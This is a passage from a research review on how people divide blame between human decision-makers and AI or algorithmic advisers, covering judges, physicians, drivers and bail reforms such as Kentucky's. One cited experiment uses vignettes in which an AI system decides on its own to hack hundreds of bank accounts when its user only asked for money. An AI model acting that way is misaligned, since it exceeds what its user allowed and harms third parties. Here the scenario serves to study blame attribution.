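The problem is worse because the 66 percent comes from a question about what the judge should have done, which respondents answered after learning that the decision had led to a death. Saying that the judge should have used better judgment is already close to blaming the judge. The question about whose evaluation the decision reflected is closer to abdication, and it also explained a significant part of the effect of following the advice. Ozer and colleagues warn that other factors can easily distort mediation results,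 that their sample had its own problems, and that their checks suggest the estimates are not very robust.

Abdication did not explain the reaction to overriding, which makes sense because a judge who rejects the advice has not let the tool decide. If the small increase in blame for overriding is real, it must have a different source, such as a feeling that the judge had been warned. The two increases may be similar only because two unrelated complaints happen to be about equally strong.

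Ozer and colleagues conclude that a judge should be able to explain why the algorithm influenced the decision, instead of repeating its output. They name the trial judge in *Loomis* as someone who failed to do this, which is a little unfair because the score was only one of the reasons he gave. They did not test whether an explanation reduces blame. It might, but a detailed defense of a fatal decision could also irritate readers who think the judge should have known better.

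### Physicians who reject a computer's advice

Following a machine's advice does seem to give physicians some protection. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed American adults as potential jurors in March 2020. Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, the researchers kept 1,356, excluding mainly those who failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses.

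The system recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepts or rejects the recommendation. This gives four stories, and the treatment harms the patient in all of them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Accepting standard advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting it scored 5.09 and rejecting it 4.55, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both the advice and the usual treatment. A physician who receives standard advice is safer accepting it, while one who receives nonstandard advice gains nothing by rejecting it.

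To compare this with the judge, it helps to regroup the stories by what the physician did. Ozer and colleagues kept the judge's decision fixed and changed the advice, so the matching comparison is between physicians who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians, so the table includes their results:

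| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended it | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

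(The article prints one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, but its other statistics show that it must be 6.07.)

In the original experiment, the AI's support added 1.22 points whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whatever the AI recommended. The two effects were also additive in the later American sample, but there the AI's support added only 0.42 points.

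Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a successful replication. The pattern held, but the benefit of following the AI fell by about two-thirds. Opinions of AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023. Part of the drop may also come from the wording, since participants in the later survey were asked to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, and the question referred to the acceptance or rejection of the AI's advice.

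The German physicians' views matter because courts in Germany appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The sample included only 248 physicians, all from academic hospitals. They were more lenient than laypeople and judged the physician who accepted the nonstandard dose to be as reasonable as the one who accepted the standard dose. The AI's support had the least effect on German adults, adding 0.30 points to their ratings for the standard dose and 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

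On a scale from 0 to 1, the American physician's advantage from following the AI is about 0.20 in the first experiment, from 2020, and 0.07 in the second. The judge's corresponding advantage in Ozer and colleagues' first study is −0.03. The gap between the physician and the judge is therefore large based on the 2020 experiment and modest based on the later one.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results may come from the questions they asked. Tobia and colleagues asked whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. If a respected system recommended the same dose, that is evidence that a reasonable physician could have chosen it. Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame the judge deserved, which doesn't invite the same inference because people can blame a judge even for a defensible decision.

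The cases also differ in how much laypeople think they know. Few people have an opinion about the right dose of a chemotherapy drug, so they must rely almost entirely on the AI's recommendation. But most people have an opinion about giving probation to a repeat drunk driver, and the danger is obvious without an algorithm, so a warning adds little and a recommendation of probation may look foolish. Advice might protect a judge better when the right answer is less obvious.

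Finally, people may expect different things from the two professions. A patient wants treatment that works and cares little who thought of it. A judge has a public duty to decide, and the respondents who complained of abdication seemed to think this duty requires the judge to do the thinking. To find out whether the profession matters, researchers would have to describe a physician and a judge facing equally difficult cases and ask respondents the same question about both. The physician experiments also had no version without an AI system, so they show that physicians are safer from blame when they accept its advice than when they reject it, but not that they are safer with AI than without it.

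### Mistakes in the other direction

In Ozer and colleagues' stories, the judge always grants probation and the advice varies. A real judge never chooses between these cases, because in court the advice is fixed and the judge chooses the sentence. A judge advised to send a defendant to prison can follow the advice or override it and grant probation. Only overriding it can lead to news that the defendant has killed a pedestrian.

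| Advice | Judge's decision | Defendant reoffends, or would have | Defendant does not, or would not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Probation (follows) | In both studies | Missing |
| Prison | Probation (overrides) | In both studies | Missing |
| Prison | Prison (follows) | Missing | Missing |
| Probation | Prison (overrides) | Missing | Missing |

The two studies cover two of the eight possibilities. Neither includes a judge who overrides the advice and turns out to be right, such as one who gives probation to a man the software rated as dangerous, and the man stays sober and finds work. People might give that judge more credit than one who followed the software, because the good result is clearly the judge's own. They might also give none, since nothing went wrong. Until such cases are tested, nobody can say whether the chance of credit makes up for the risk of blame.

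The missing rows on imprisonment matter at least as much. Ozer and colleagues cite evidence that the public judges the two kinds of error differently, but explain that they could not study unnecessary imprisonment because nobody can know what the defendant would have done if free. An experimenter can get around part of this problem by writing a story in which another man confesses to the crime, or the defendant loses his job and home while in prison, and then varying whether the judge followed the software.

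These gaps limit what the results imply about a judge's incentives. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant on probation does serious harm. If the judge thinks only about blame, and nobody notices an unnecessary prison sentence, the expected cost of granting probation is:

*expected blame* = *p* · *B*

A judge risks almost no blame by choosing prison, which pushes a timid judge toward prison with or without the software. The software can only change *B*. In the first study, *B* was 0.54 points higher when the judge overrode the algorithm, so with a *p* of 0.2 the expected blame rises by about 0.1 points. *B* was 0.81 points higher when the algorithm recommended probation, so even favorable advice made probation slightly riskier for the judge.

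This is bad news for reformers who hope that risk scores will make judges comfortable with sending fewer people to prison. Ozer and colleagues say that algorithms will not provide a shortcut for addressing mass incarceration in the United States. But this conclusion depends on judges knowing how the public reacts. Judges who wrongly believe that the algorithm will protect them from blame may still release more people because of it. Finding out whether judges believe this requires evidence from real bail decisions.

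Average survey responses may also miss the backlash and criticism that worried Surden, which usually come from a few people, such as a victim's family, a reporter or a rival candidate. A rival could run an advertisement saying that the judge ignored a computer's warning, and this might persuade people who would not have thought of it themselves. Surden also had in mind a numerical score, while Ozer and colleagues varied a recommendation to imprison or not. If overriding a score is so damaging to a judge because of the score's false precision, a study using a plain recommendation would not show the effect.

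A newer experiment comes closer to testing an error that hurts the defendant. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 adults read about a legal decision that turned out to be inappropriate because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, AI only searches for and organizes documents, and a human reviewer assesses the evidence independently. In another, AI makes a recommendation that the reviewer can inspect, revise or reject. In the third, AI does most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checks for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

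People held the reviewer less responsible the more the AI did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 when the reviewer worked from the AI's documents, 4.44 when the AI made a recommendation, and 3.87 when the AI did the most. The last drop is expected, because a person with little control over a decision seems less responsible for it. The first is harder to reconcile with Ozer and colleagues, because the reviewer could still reject the recommendation, much like a judge who follows an algorithm.

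The comparison groups may explain some of the conflict. In their first version, Liu and Li stressed that the reviewer assessed the evidence independently, which invites readers to hold that person fully responsible. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the judge without advice simply granted probation. The measures differ too. Liu and Li combined five questions about blame, accountability, legal responsibility, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation, while Ozer and colleagues asked only about blame. People may think a judge who followed advice shares responsibility for the decision and still blame the judge just as much for making it.

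The newer study is also weaker evidence. Its participants were between 18 and 35, came from a single city and mostly had a university education. The AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene all changed together from story to story, so nobody can tell which of these mattered. The reviewer never rejected the AI's recommendation, and the outcome was always bad. Liu and Li could not determine why 18 potential participants dropped out of the sample, or confirm that the study was preregistered.

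Even so, it raises a problem for the idea that abdication increases blame. The reviewer who barely looked at the case most clearly let a machine decide, yet people held that reviewer the least responsible of the three. Perhaps people blame a judge who chooses to defer, but excuse a reviewer whose job is only to confirm. Researchers could test this with a story in which either the judge or the court that employs the judge decides to hand the work to the software.

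## How responsibility is divided between judge and machine

Liu and Li found that people hold a reviewer less responsible when software does more of the work. Some of that responsibility may have shifted to the software. Many arguments about algorithmic advice assume something like this, treating blame as a fixed sum, so that blaming the machine more means blaming the judge less. Judges would then have a selfish reason to want such tools in the courtroom.

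Blame doesn't have to be split between the judge and the machine. A parent who learns that two children broke a window together does not usually scold each child half as much. Similarly, people may blame software for bad advice without blaming the judge any less for taking it.

### Shares and separate ratings

Whether blame looks like a fixed sum depends partly on how researchers ask about it. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then kills someone. Leaving aside the defendant's own blame, one group of readers learns that the judge decided alone and rates the judge's blame at 70 out of 100. Another group learns that the judge followed software and rates the judge's blame at 80 and the software's at 60. The second group's ratings can total 140 because readers rate the judge and the software separately.

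Now suppose the researcher tells the second group to divide 100 points between the judge and the software. If those readers keep the same proportions, the result is:

*judge's share* = 80 / (80 + 60) × 100 ≈ 57

| | Judge decides alone | Judge follows software |
|---|---|---|
| Blame on the judge, rated separately | 70 | 80 |
| Blame on the software, rated separately | none | 60 |
| Judge's share of 100 points | 100 | 57 |

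A researcher who divided blame into shares would report that the software cut the judge's blame almost in half, even though readers blamed the judge 10 points more. Shares are useful in civil suits, where juries in many American states divide fault into percentages to determine who pays what. But a survey that asks for shares cannot show that a machine left the judge's blame unchanged, because any share given to the machine must be taken from someone else.

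Separate ratings have a different weakness, which is that they don't limit the total number of points. An angry reader can give everyone 100, so a high total may reflect how terrible the outcome was more than each party's part in it.

A better test uses separate ratings and compares them with and without the machine:

*displacement* = fall in the human's rating / rise in the machine's rating

Displacement is the amount by which the human's blame falls for each unit of blame the machine receives. It is 1 if the total blame is fixed, 0 if the machine's blame is added to the human's, and negative if the human's blame rises too. Readers of Ozer and colleagues' courtroom story blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less, so displacement was zero or negative.

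Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 388 people about a driver who crashes a car equipped with an AI warning assistant, which was either active or inactive. On a 200-point scale, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. Displacement, the driver's loss divided by the assistant's gain, was therefore about 0.6. Even when the assistant was active, participants rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

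The assistant in these stories only spoke a warning or made the steering wheel vibrate, and participants gave similar ratings either way. Most of them also described it as a tool. A risk score does about as little, so people might hold it partly responsible too.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues used the same crash story but did not call the warning system AI. They conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with an ordinary tool. The tool indeed gained no responsibility, but the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the tool was active. This fall was not statistically significant in the regression, though the confidence interval for the simple difference (about 6 to 29 points) excludes zero. If the fall is real, some of the 28 points the driver lost in the AI version did not go to the AI. People may just be more lenient toward a driver whose warning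 system was working.

A judge also has more time than a driver. A driver warned a second before a crash can hardly weigh the warning against other evidence, while a judge's job is mostly to weigh evidence.

### Eight kinds of responsibility in a bail case

Lima and colleagues ran two studies using 100 real defendants from the Broward County COMPAS data. In the adviser study, 200 people rated human and AI advisers to a judge. In the decision-maker study, 194 people rated human judges and AI programs that decided bail alone. Each participant read eight cases, half with a human in the role and half with an AI program, and learned whether each defendant reoffended within two years.

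Participants rated their agreement with statements about eight notions of responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3. The table shows how much higher they rated the human than the AI. Blame and praise have separate rows, although the researchers counted them as one notion. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Notion | What the statement claims | Human minus AI, advisers | Human minus AI, decision-makers |
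|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has the authority to prevent the harm | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power | Has the skills to prevent it | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Task | Preventing it is this agent's job | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | Should make sure it does not happen | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17* | −0.02 |
| Cause | Led to the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad outcome | 0.11 | 0.03 |
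| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Praise | Deserves praise for a good outcome | 0.13 | 0.46* |

People held humans more responsible than AI for the work, mainly because they thought humans had more authority and skill. When something went wrong, they blamed the two about equally, but only a little, since blame and liability received the lowest ratings of any kind of responsibility. Answerability received the highest, which is awkward for a tool like COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

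Participants thought the AI less obliged and less able than the human to prevent the harm, yet blamed it no less, which the path model of blame does not easily explain. Lima and colleagues point to causation, which participants attributed equally to both. Perhaps participants focused on the bail decision, which someone made intentionally, and did not consider prevention. They may also have thought that an adviser without the necessary skills should not have given advice.

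These results cannot settle whether responsibility is a fixed sum divided between judge and machine. Participants in the adviser study rated only the adviser, so the ratings would look the same whether an AI adviser took blame from the judge or added to it. The judge also always followed the advice, because the COMPAS data do not record what real judges decided.

The cases do cover mistakes that Ozer and colleagues' stories left out, such as jailing someone who would not have reoffended. On average, participants blamed advisers 0.9 points less for recommending jail than for recommending release, and decision-makers 1.1 points less for choosing jail than for choosing release. These gaps are far larger than any difference in blame between human and machine.

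### How much the machine decides

A risk score leaves the judge to choose both the goal and the means, but other systems make more of these choices themselves. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how this affects blame with a story about a bank robbery. In the story, Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

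| What Brown and the AI did | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Brown mentions needing funds and the AI chooses both goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The two blame ratings add up to more than 100 in every version, with totals of 134, 123 and 123. The differences between these totals are small enough to be due to chance, so the total looks fixed, even though the split between judge and machine changes a great deal.

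But a simpler explanation is that Brown orders a crime in the first version and does nothing illegal in the others, so he would deserve less blame in those even if nobody blamed the AI. To measure displacement, researchers would have to keep Brown's behavior the same and change only the machine.

People also blamed Brown about equally whether he had asked the AI for quick money or only told it about his political ambitions. A blame rating of nearly 50 is high for someone who only talked to an AI that then committed bank fraud.

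Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, which brings the story closer to a courtroom, because the AI now proposes and a human acts. When the AI told a person to hack the bank and the person did, participants gave the person 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When the AI only asked for money and the person thought of hacking, the person got 94 and the AI 26. Whichever role a human played, the human got more blame than an AI in the same role:

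| Role | Blame on a human | Blame on an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the ordered hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides on its own to hack | 94 | 74 |

The comparison is imperfect because a separate group of people, about seven years older on average, received the role-swapped stories. But the gaps are between 20 and 40 points, so age alone is unlikely to explain them. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as less free. A judge who receives a recommendation is freer than either, because the law expects judges to reject bad recommendations.

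Their result also differs from those of the bail studies, where people blamed humans and AI alike. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, while releasing a defendant who reoffends is usually an honest mistake. Blame depends strongly on intentions, and people may see bad intentions more readily in a human than in an AI.

### People who will not blame a machine

People disagree about whether software can deserve blame at all, and an average blame rating does not show this. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people on AI systems that made decisions themselves. In one, a company's AI rejects a job applicant. In the others, a hospital's AI puts a patient at the back of the emergency room queue, and in some versions the patient dies. Participants used a scale from 0 to 6 to rate the blame of the AI, its developer and the organization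 using it, and they explained their ratings.

The researchers sorted 993 usable explanations into overlapping groups. In 417, people blamed the machine outright or stressed its part in the decision. In 174, about one in six, they said a machine can't be blamed, with remarks such as "blame cannot be assigned to software." Many others pointed to the programming or to the people who should have checked the AI's work.

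In one regression, people who blamed the AI more did not blame the developer and the organization correspondingly less. Explanations that stressed the machine's role were associated with 1.77 more points of blame on the AI, 0.33 more on the developer and 0.04 less on the organization. If blame were a fixed sum, the developer and the organization together would have received 1.77 fewer points. People who rejected the idea of blaming machines gave the AI 1.36 fewer points, but they did not make up for it by blaming the humans more.

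This is fairly good evidence against a fixed sum, but these opinions were not randomly assigned. Some people give high ratings to everybody, which could hide a trade-off that each person makes. There was a hint of this trade-off in the two hospital experiments, where people who mentioned the developer or the hospital blamed the AI less and the hospital slightly more. Also, explaining that the system is to blame is nearly the same as giving it a high blame rating, so the explanations unsurprisingly predict the ratings well.

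Randomly assigned changes to the story give cleaner evidence. When the AI said that it had turned Taylor down for being a woman, people blamed the developer and the company more, but not the AI, and they blamed nobody less. Lima and colleagues suggest that people don't think of a machine as prejudiced. If a risk score treated Black defendants unfairly, the public might therefore be angry at the people who built it and the court that bought it. That is a guess, because the stories don't involve courts, and the users in them are organizations, not individuals with the standing of a judge.

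### Credit

People can divide praise differently from blame. In Lima and colleagues' bail studies, people praised a human judge 0.46 points more than an AI that decided alone, but blamed the two equally. Human and AI advisers received about the same praise. The researchers suggest that the judge earns more praise for controlling the outcome, and that people may see little point in praising a program.

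The second suggestion leaves open why people would blame a program at all. Lima and colleagues answer that blame comes from a strong urge to condemn harm, and that praise has no comparable urge behind it. That is plausible, but the difference between the two roles is uncertain. The studies had separate participants, and finding a significant gap for decision-makers but not for advisers does not show that the two gaps differ.

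In Longin and colleagues' driving stories, people held the AI assistant much more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one. Another 358 people read that the driver avoided the crash. With the assistant active, its responsibility rating rose by 137 points and the driver's fell by 43, so displacement was 43 / 137, or about 0.3. People held the assistant about as responsible as the driver for avoiding the crash, and rated it 86 points higher than the assistant in the crash story. The driver's rating hardly depended on the outcome. Ratings of blame and praise showed the same pattern.

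This does not contradict the bail studies, because the comparisons differ. Lima and colleagues compared humans with AI in the same role, while Longin and colleagues compared an AI that succeeded with one that failed. An AI could get less praise than a human judge and still get more praise than blame.

Longin and colleagues connect their result to how people judge human advisers, whom they tend to see as more in control, and so more responsible, when things go well. But the assistant's behavior may explain the result better. In these stories, the assistant gives a warning whether or not the accident happens, so even in the crash it did what it was supposed to do, and people had little reason to blame it. An assistant that told the driver to speed up before a crash would probably get more blame. The comparison between the two outcomes is also not a strict experiment, because the group that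 read about each outcome was recruited separately.

A driver who swerves in time after a warning knows roughly what would have happened otherwise, but in court nobody sees the crime that a detained defendant would have committed, so there is little to give credit for.

Researchers have barely tested how much credit judges get when they follow or override the advice and turn out to be right. The adviser study included releases that ended well, but participants rated the adviser rather than a judge. In the decision-maker study, participants rated a judge, but that judge had no advice to follow or reject.

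One guess from the driving results is that a judge who correctly follows the advice will share the credit with the software, while one who correctly rejects it will get all the credit. If following advice also doesn't reduce blame, as Ozer and colleagues found, using the software would be bad for a judge's reputation, because the judge would get less credit for good decisions and no less blame for bad ones. Judges who care about praise would then have a reason to override good advice now and then. But this guess combines results from two professions, and drivers who followed the AI received less blame as well as less credit.

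### Blame that spreads and blame that lands on the nearest human

Usually, a company or foundation designs the formula behind a risk score, local officials decide how much risk is too much, the court adopts the tool, and a judge signs the order. One account of the human in the loop holds that responsibility spreads among all of them until nobody has very much. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contribute.

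People might also deliberately blame an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect act, which Lima and colleagues describe as "agency laundering." They mention Facebook, which pointed to its algorithm when it emerged that advertisers could target antisemitic categories of users.

On the other account, blame concentrates on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish argues that people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator," according to a summary from EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

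The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* presents her argument that control is in practice distributed across several actors, so a human in the loop cannot always overrule the machine. Most people find hybrid procedures about as fair as a human deciding alone. The judge's presence may reassure the public beforehand and give it someone to blame afterward, even when others share control over the decision.

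Two of Carro and Lagnado's later experiments fit the first account. One added the company that developed the AI. The company had either released the AI after testing showed it could attack banks, or had not bothered to test it. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses, and their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The fall was significant when the user had asked only for money, even though this version also said he had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

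The other experiment presented the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agent that carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked for money, and who had done the least of the three, fell from about 50 to 28, while the two parts received 70 and 79. Total blame rose from 123 to 177, so it was not a fixed sum here either. Blame did not fall in the same way for a user who ordered the hack, who received 93.

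Part of the effect may come from how people use rating scales. Someone who has just given two guilty parties high ratings may rate a third lower by comparison. But that could happen in real life too, when a newspaper lists everyone who contributed to a disaster.

The lower responsibility ratings for the driver and for Liu and Li's reviewer also fit this account. Lima and colleagues suspect that people assigned little liability to advisers and decision-makers because they expected the court or the government to pay, or thought nobody would. They cite a 2014 report that at least 21 American states paid nothing to people they had wrongly convicted. The survey did not ask about courts or governments, so this explanation is a guess.

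Three findings fit Elish's account better. In the role-swapped stories, a human who acted on an AI's instructions got 30 points more blame than the AI. A man who had only mentioned that he needed money still got a rating of 49 points, and blame on the judge in Ozer and colleagues' study did not fall.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether a person's blame falls when others are involved, and Elish's concerns whether the blame exceeds the person's control. Suppose readers give a judge 80 points of blame for a bad release made alone and 60 for the same release made on a tool's advice. The judge's blame has fallen. But if the judge had three minutes per case, could not check the formula, and controlled only a quarter of the outcome, blame in proportion to control would be 20 points, so the judge would still receive three times a fair share.

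Blame ratings alone can't show that a judge is a moral crumple zone, because researchers also need a standard for how much control the judge had. A judge formally has complete control and can reject any score, which makes the comparison with a trapped operator look weak, but actual control depends on the court. A judge who has time, a public formula and other evidence deserves most of the blame for a careless release, while one with a crowded docket and a secret formula is closer to the people Elish describes.

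For judges who really decide, the evidence leans toward Elish's account, mainly because of Ozer and colleagues' study. Only they compared a judge alone with a judge who had advice and also asked participants about the algorithm. For people who only confirm what a machine has done, the evidence leans toward responsibility being spread between person and machine. The evidence is not strong in either case, because the drivers, hackers and reviewers in the other studies lack a judge's authority.

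The experiments with judges also leave out most of the people who might share the blame, and none asks participants to rate the judge, the vendor and the court together. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that a report of a vendor's negligence would help a judge who had made an understandable mistake more than one who had knowingly taken a risk. Researchers have yet to test this prediction, but it is the most useful one the results offer, because accused judges will often begin their defense by mentioning the vendor.

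Even if survey respondents rated the judge and the software equally responsible, most of the practical consequences would fall on the judge. An AI system has no assets with which to compensate a victim, as Lima and colleagues point out, and no job to lose. The vendor has both money and a reputation, but a news report about a bad release is more likely to name the judge.

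## Whether judges expect blame and act on it

A judge who expects blame after a bad release may follow official advice for protection, whether or not the public would accept that excuse. Surveys of the public don't measure what judges expect, so researchers have mostly had to infer it from judges' decisions. The most careful attempt uses a change in Kentucky's bail law.

### A new recommendation based on an old score

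*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines the first bail decision in about 131,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013. After each arrest, a court officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment and phoned a judge. The checklist gave up to 24 points, but the officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Albright calls release without that requirement lenient bail.

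On June 8, 2011, a Kentucky law began recommending lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. It made no recommendation for high scores and did not change how officers calculated the scores. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk." Most places introduce predictions and recommendations together, so nobody can separate their effects. Kentucky introduced the predictions first, so the effect of adding recommendations can be studied separately.

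Albright uses a simple model to work out what should happen next. Judges care only about damage to their reputation, and misconduct means missing court or being arrested again:

*cost of money bail* = P(jail) · *c*(jail)

*cost of lenient bail* = P(misconduct) · *c*(misconduct)

The judge picks the option with the smaller downside. In this model, misconduct by someone who posted bail money does the judge no harm, because it makes the strict choice look right.

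If a recommendation only passes on a prediction, the law should not have changed judges' decisions, since they could already hear the risk level. If following a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, *c*(misconduct) falls for low and moderate scores, and judges should grant more of those defendants lenient bail. Suppose money bail leads to jail half the time, and the judge counts jail as a loss of 1 and a visible mistake as a loss of 5. The judge then grants lenient bail when the chance of misconduct is below 10 percent. If the recommendation cuts the loss from a mistake to 4, that limit rises to 12.5 percent.

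Lenient bail for defendants with low and moderate scores rose by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31 percent. It did not rise in the same way for those with high scores. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so Albright left those offenses out.

The increase of about half covers all low and moderate cases, including many that were never close calls. For the marginal cases, Albright compared defendants just below 14 points with those at or just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only defendants below the line received the recommendation. They also received a milder label, and fewer of them had felony convictions, so Albright subtracted the gap that existed before the law. The line between low and moderate scores helps check whether the label alone had an effect, because the label changes there but the recommendation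 does not.

| Gap in lenient bail between the two sides of the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high scores | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate scores | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The check matters because the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored the level before, part of the 6.2 points could come from the label. The second row gives an estimate of how many used it:

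*share of cases using the level before the law* = 7.9 / 9.9 ≈ 0.80

The 6.2 points therefore include the effect of the recommendation plus a fifth of the effect of the label. The label's effect can be at most 6.5 / 0.80 ≈ 8.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16 percent of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, the recommendation increased that share by 30 to 40 percent. In earlier slides, Albright put the increase for marginal cases at about 50 percent, without this adjustment.

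Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge does not need a label to see that they are low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The study's main weakness is that Albright could use less than three months of data from before the law, because the state had changed the checklist in March 2011. The estimate of the gap at 14 points before the law is therefore noisy, and so is anything calculated from it.

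### Cover and other explanations

The Kentucky results fit well with the idea that judges use advice as cover against blame. The advice changed decisions at every score from 0 to 13, even where it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright also cites anecdotes. Observers in New York City courts reported that judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a defendant who later committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not match the risk assessment. But the New York judges cited a law, and the Milwaukee official was a prosecutor, so neither case shows a judge using a score to deflect blame.

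Judges may also have followed the recommendation because the legislature made it. A judge who thinks elected lawmakers should set bail policy will follow their advice even without press scrutiny.

The recommendation may also have given judges information that Albright's model leaves out. A "moderate" rating means that a defendant is riskier than someone rated low, but it doesn't specify how likely misconduct is. When the state recommends lenient bail for moderate scores, a judge may conclude that the risk is smaller than the word suggests. This explanation is less plausible for the misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be safe.

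The recommendation may instead have worked as a starting point. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which officials' arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines changed the sentences judges gave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list that study as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or option one sees. Kentucky judges had only a few minutes per call and had to give a reason only when they disagreed, so agreeing could also save them a little effort.

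Albright's data cannot separate these motives, since all of them predict more lenient bail after June 2011. According to the 2025 abstract, the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability. The abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, says only that they are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions." The second wording is safer, because the results show that something other than prediction influenced the judges, and fear of blame is one plausible explanation.

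The slides report that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. If judges had always followed the recommendation, 91.5 percent of Black and 94.8 percent of white defendants would have received lenient bail; the actual shares were 36.7 and 46 percent. Judges who saw more Black defendants also responded less to the law, and Albright suggests that how well a recommendation protects a judge from blame may depend on who lives in the county. Judges in counties with more Black defendants might expect local critics to be less forgiving. But racial bias in how judges read the same score would produce a similar pattern even if judges gave no thought to critics.

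### How often judges reject the advice

These percentages also show that Kentucky judges often departed from the tool. Even if every grant of lenient bail went to someone for whom the law recommended it, judges rejected the recommendation more than half the time. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, because some people who would have paid bail to go home now go home without paying.

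Judges elsewhere agree with the advice more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges. According to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the outcome went against the recommendation in 23 percent of cases:

| Recommendation | Share of cases | Released before trial | Outcome against the advice, as a share of all cases |
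|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 80% | 88% | 0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 10% |
| Detain | 20% | 67% | 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 13% |

Two-thirds of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining went free at some point before trial. If judges were mainly afraid of ignoring a warning, one would expect them to depart from the advice least often in these cases. Judges probably did not intend some of these releases, though, because the count includes anyone who paid money bail.

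Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed it 70 percent of the time. They released people who went on to offend, and were strict with people who did not, about as often with the tool as without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely on such tools too much. In Virginia, a risk tool's influence on sentences shrank over time.

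### Whether overriding helps

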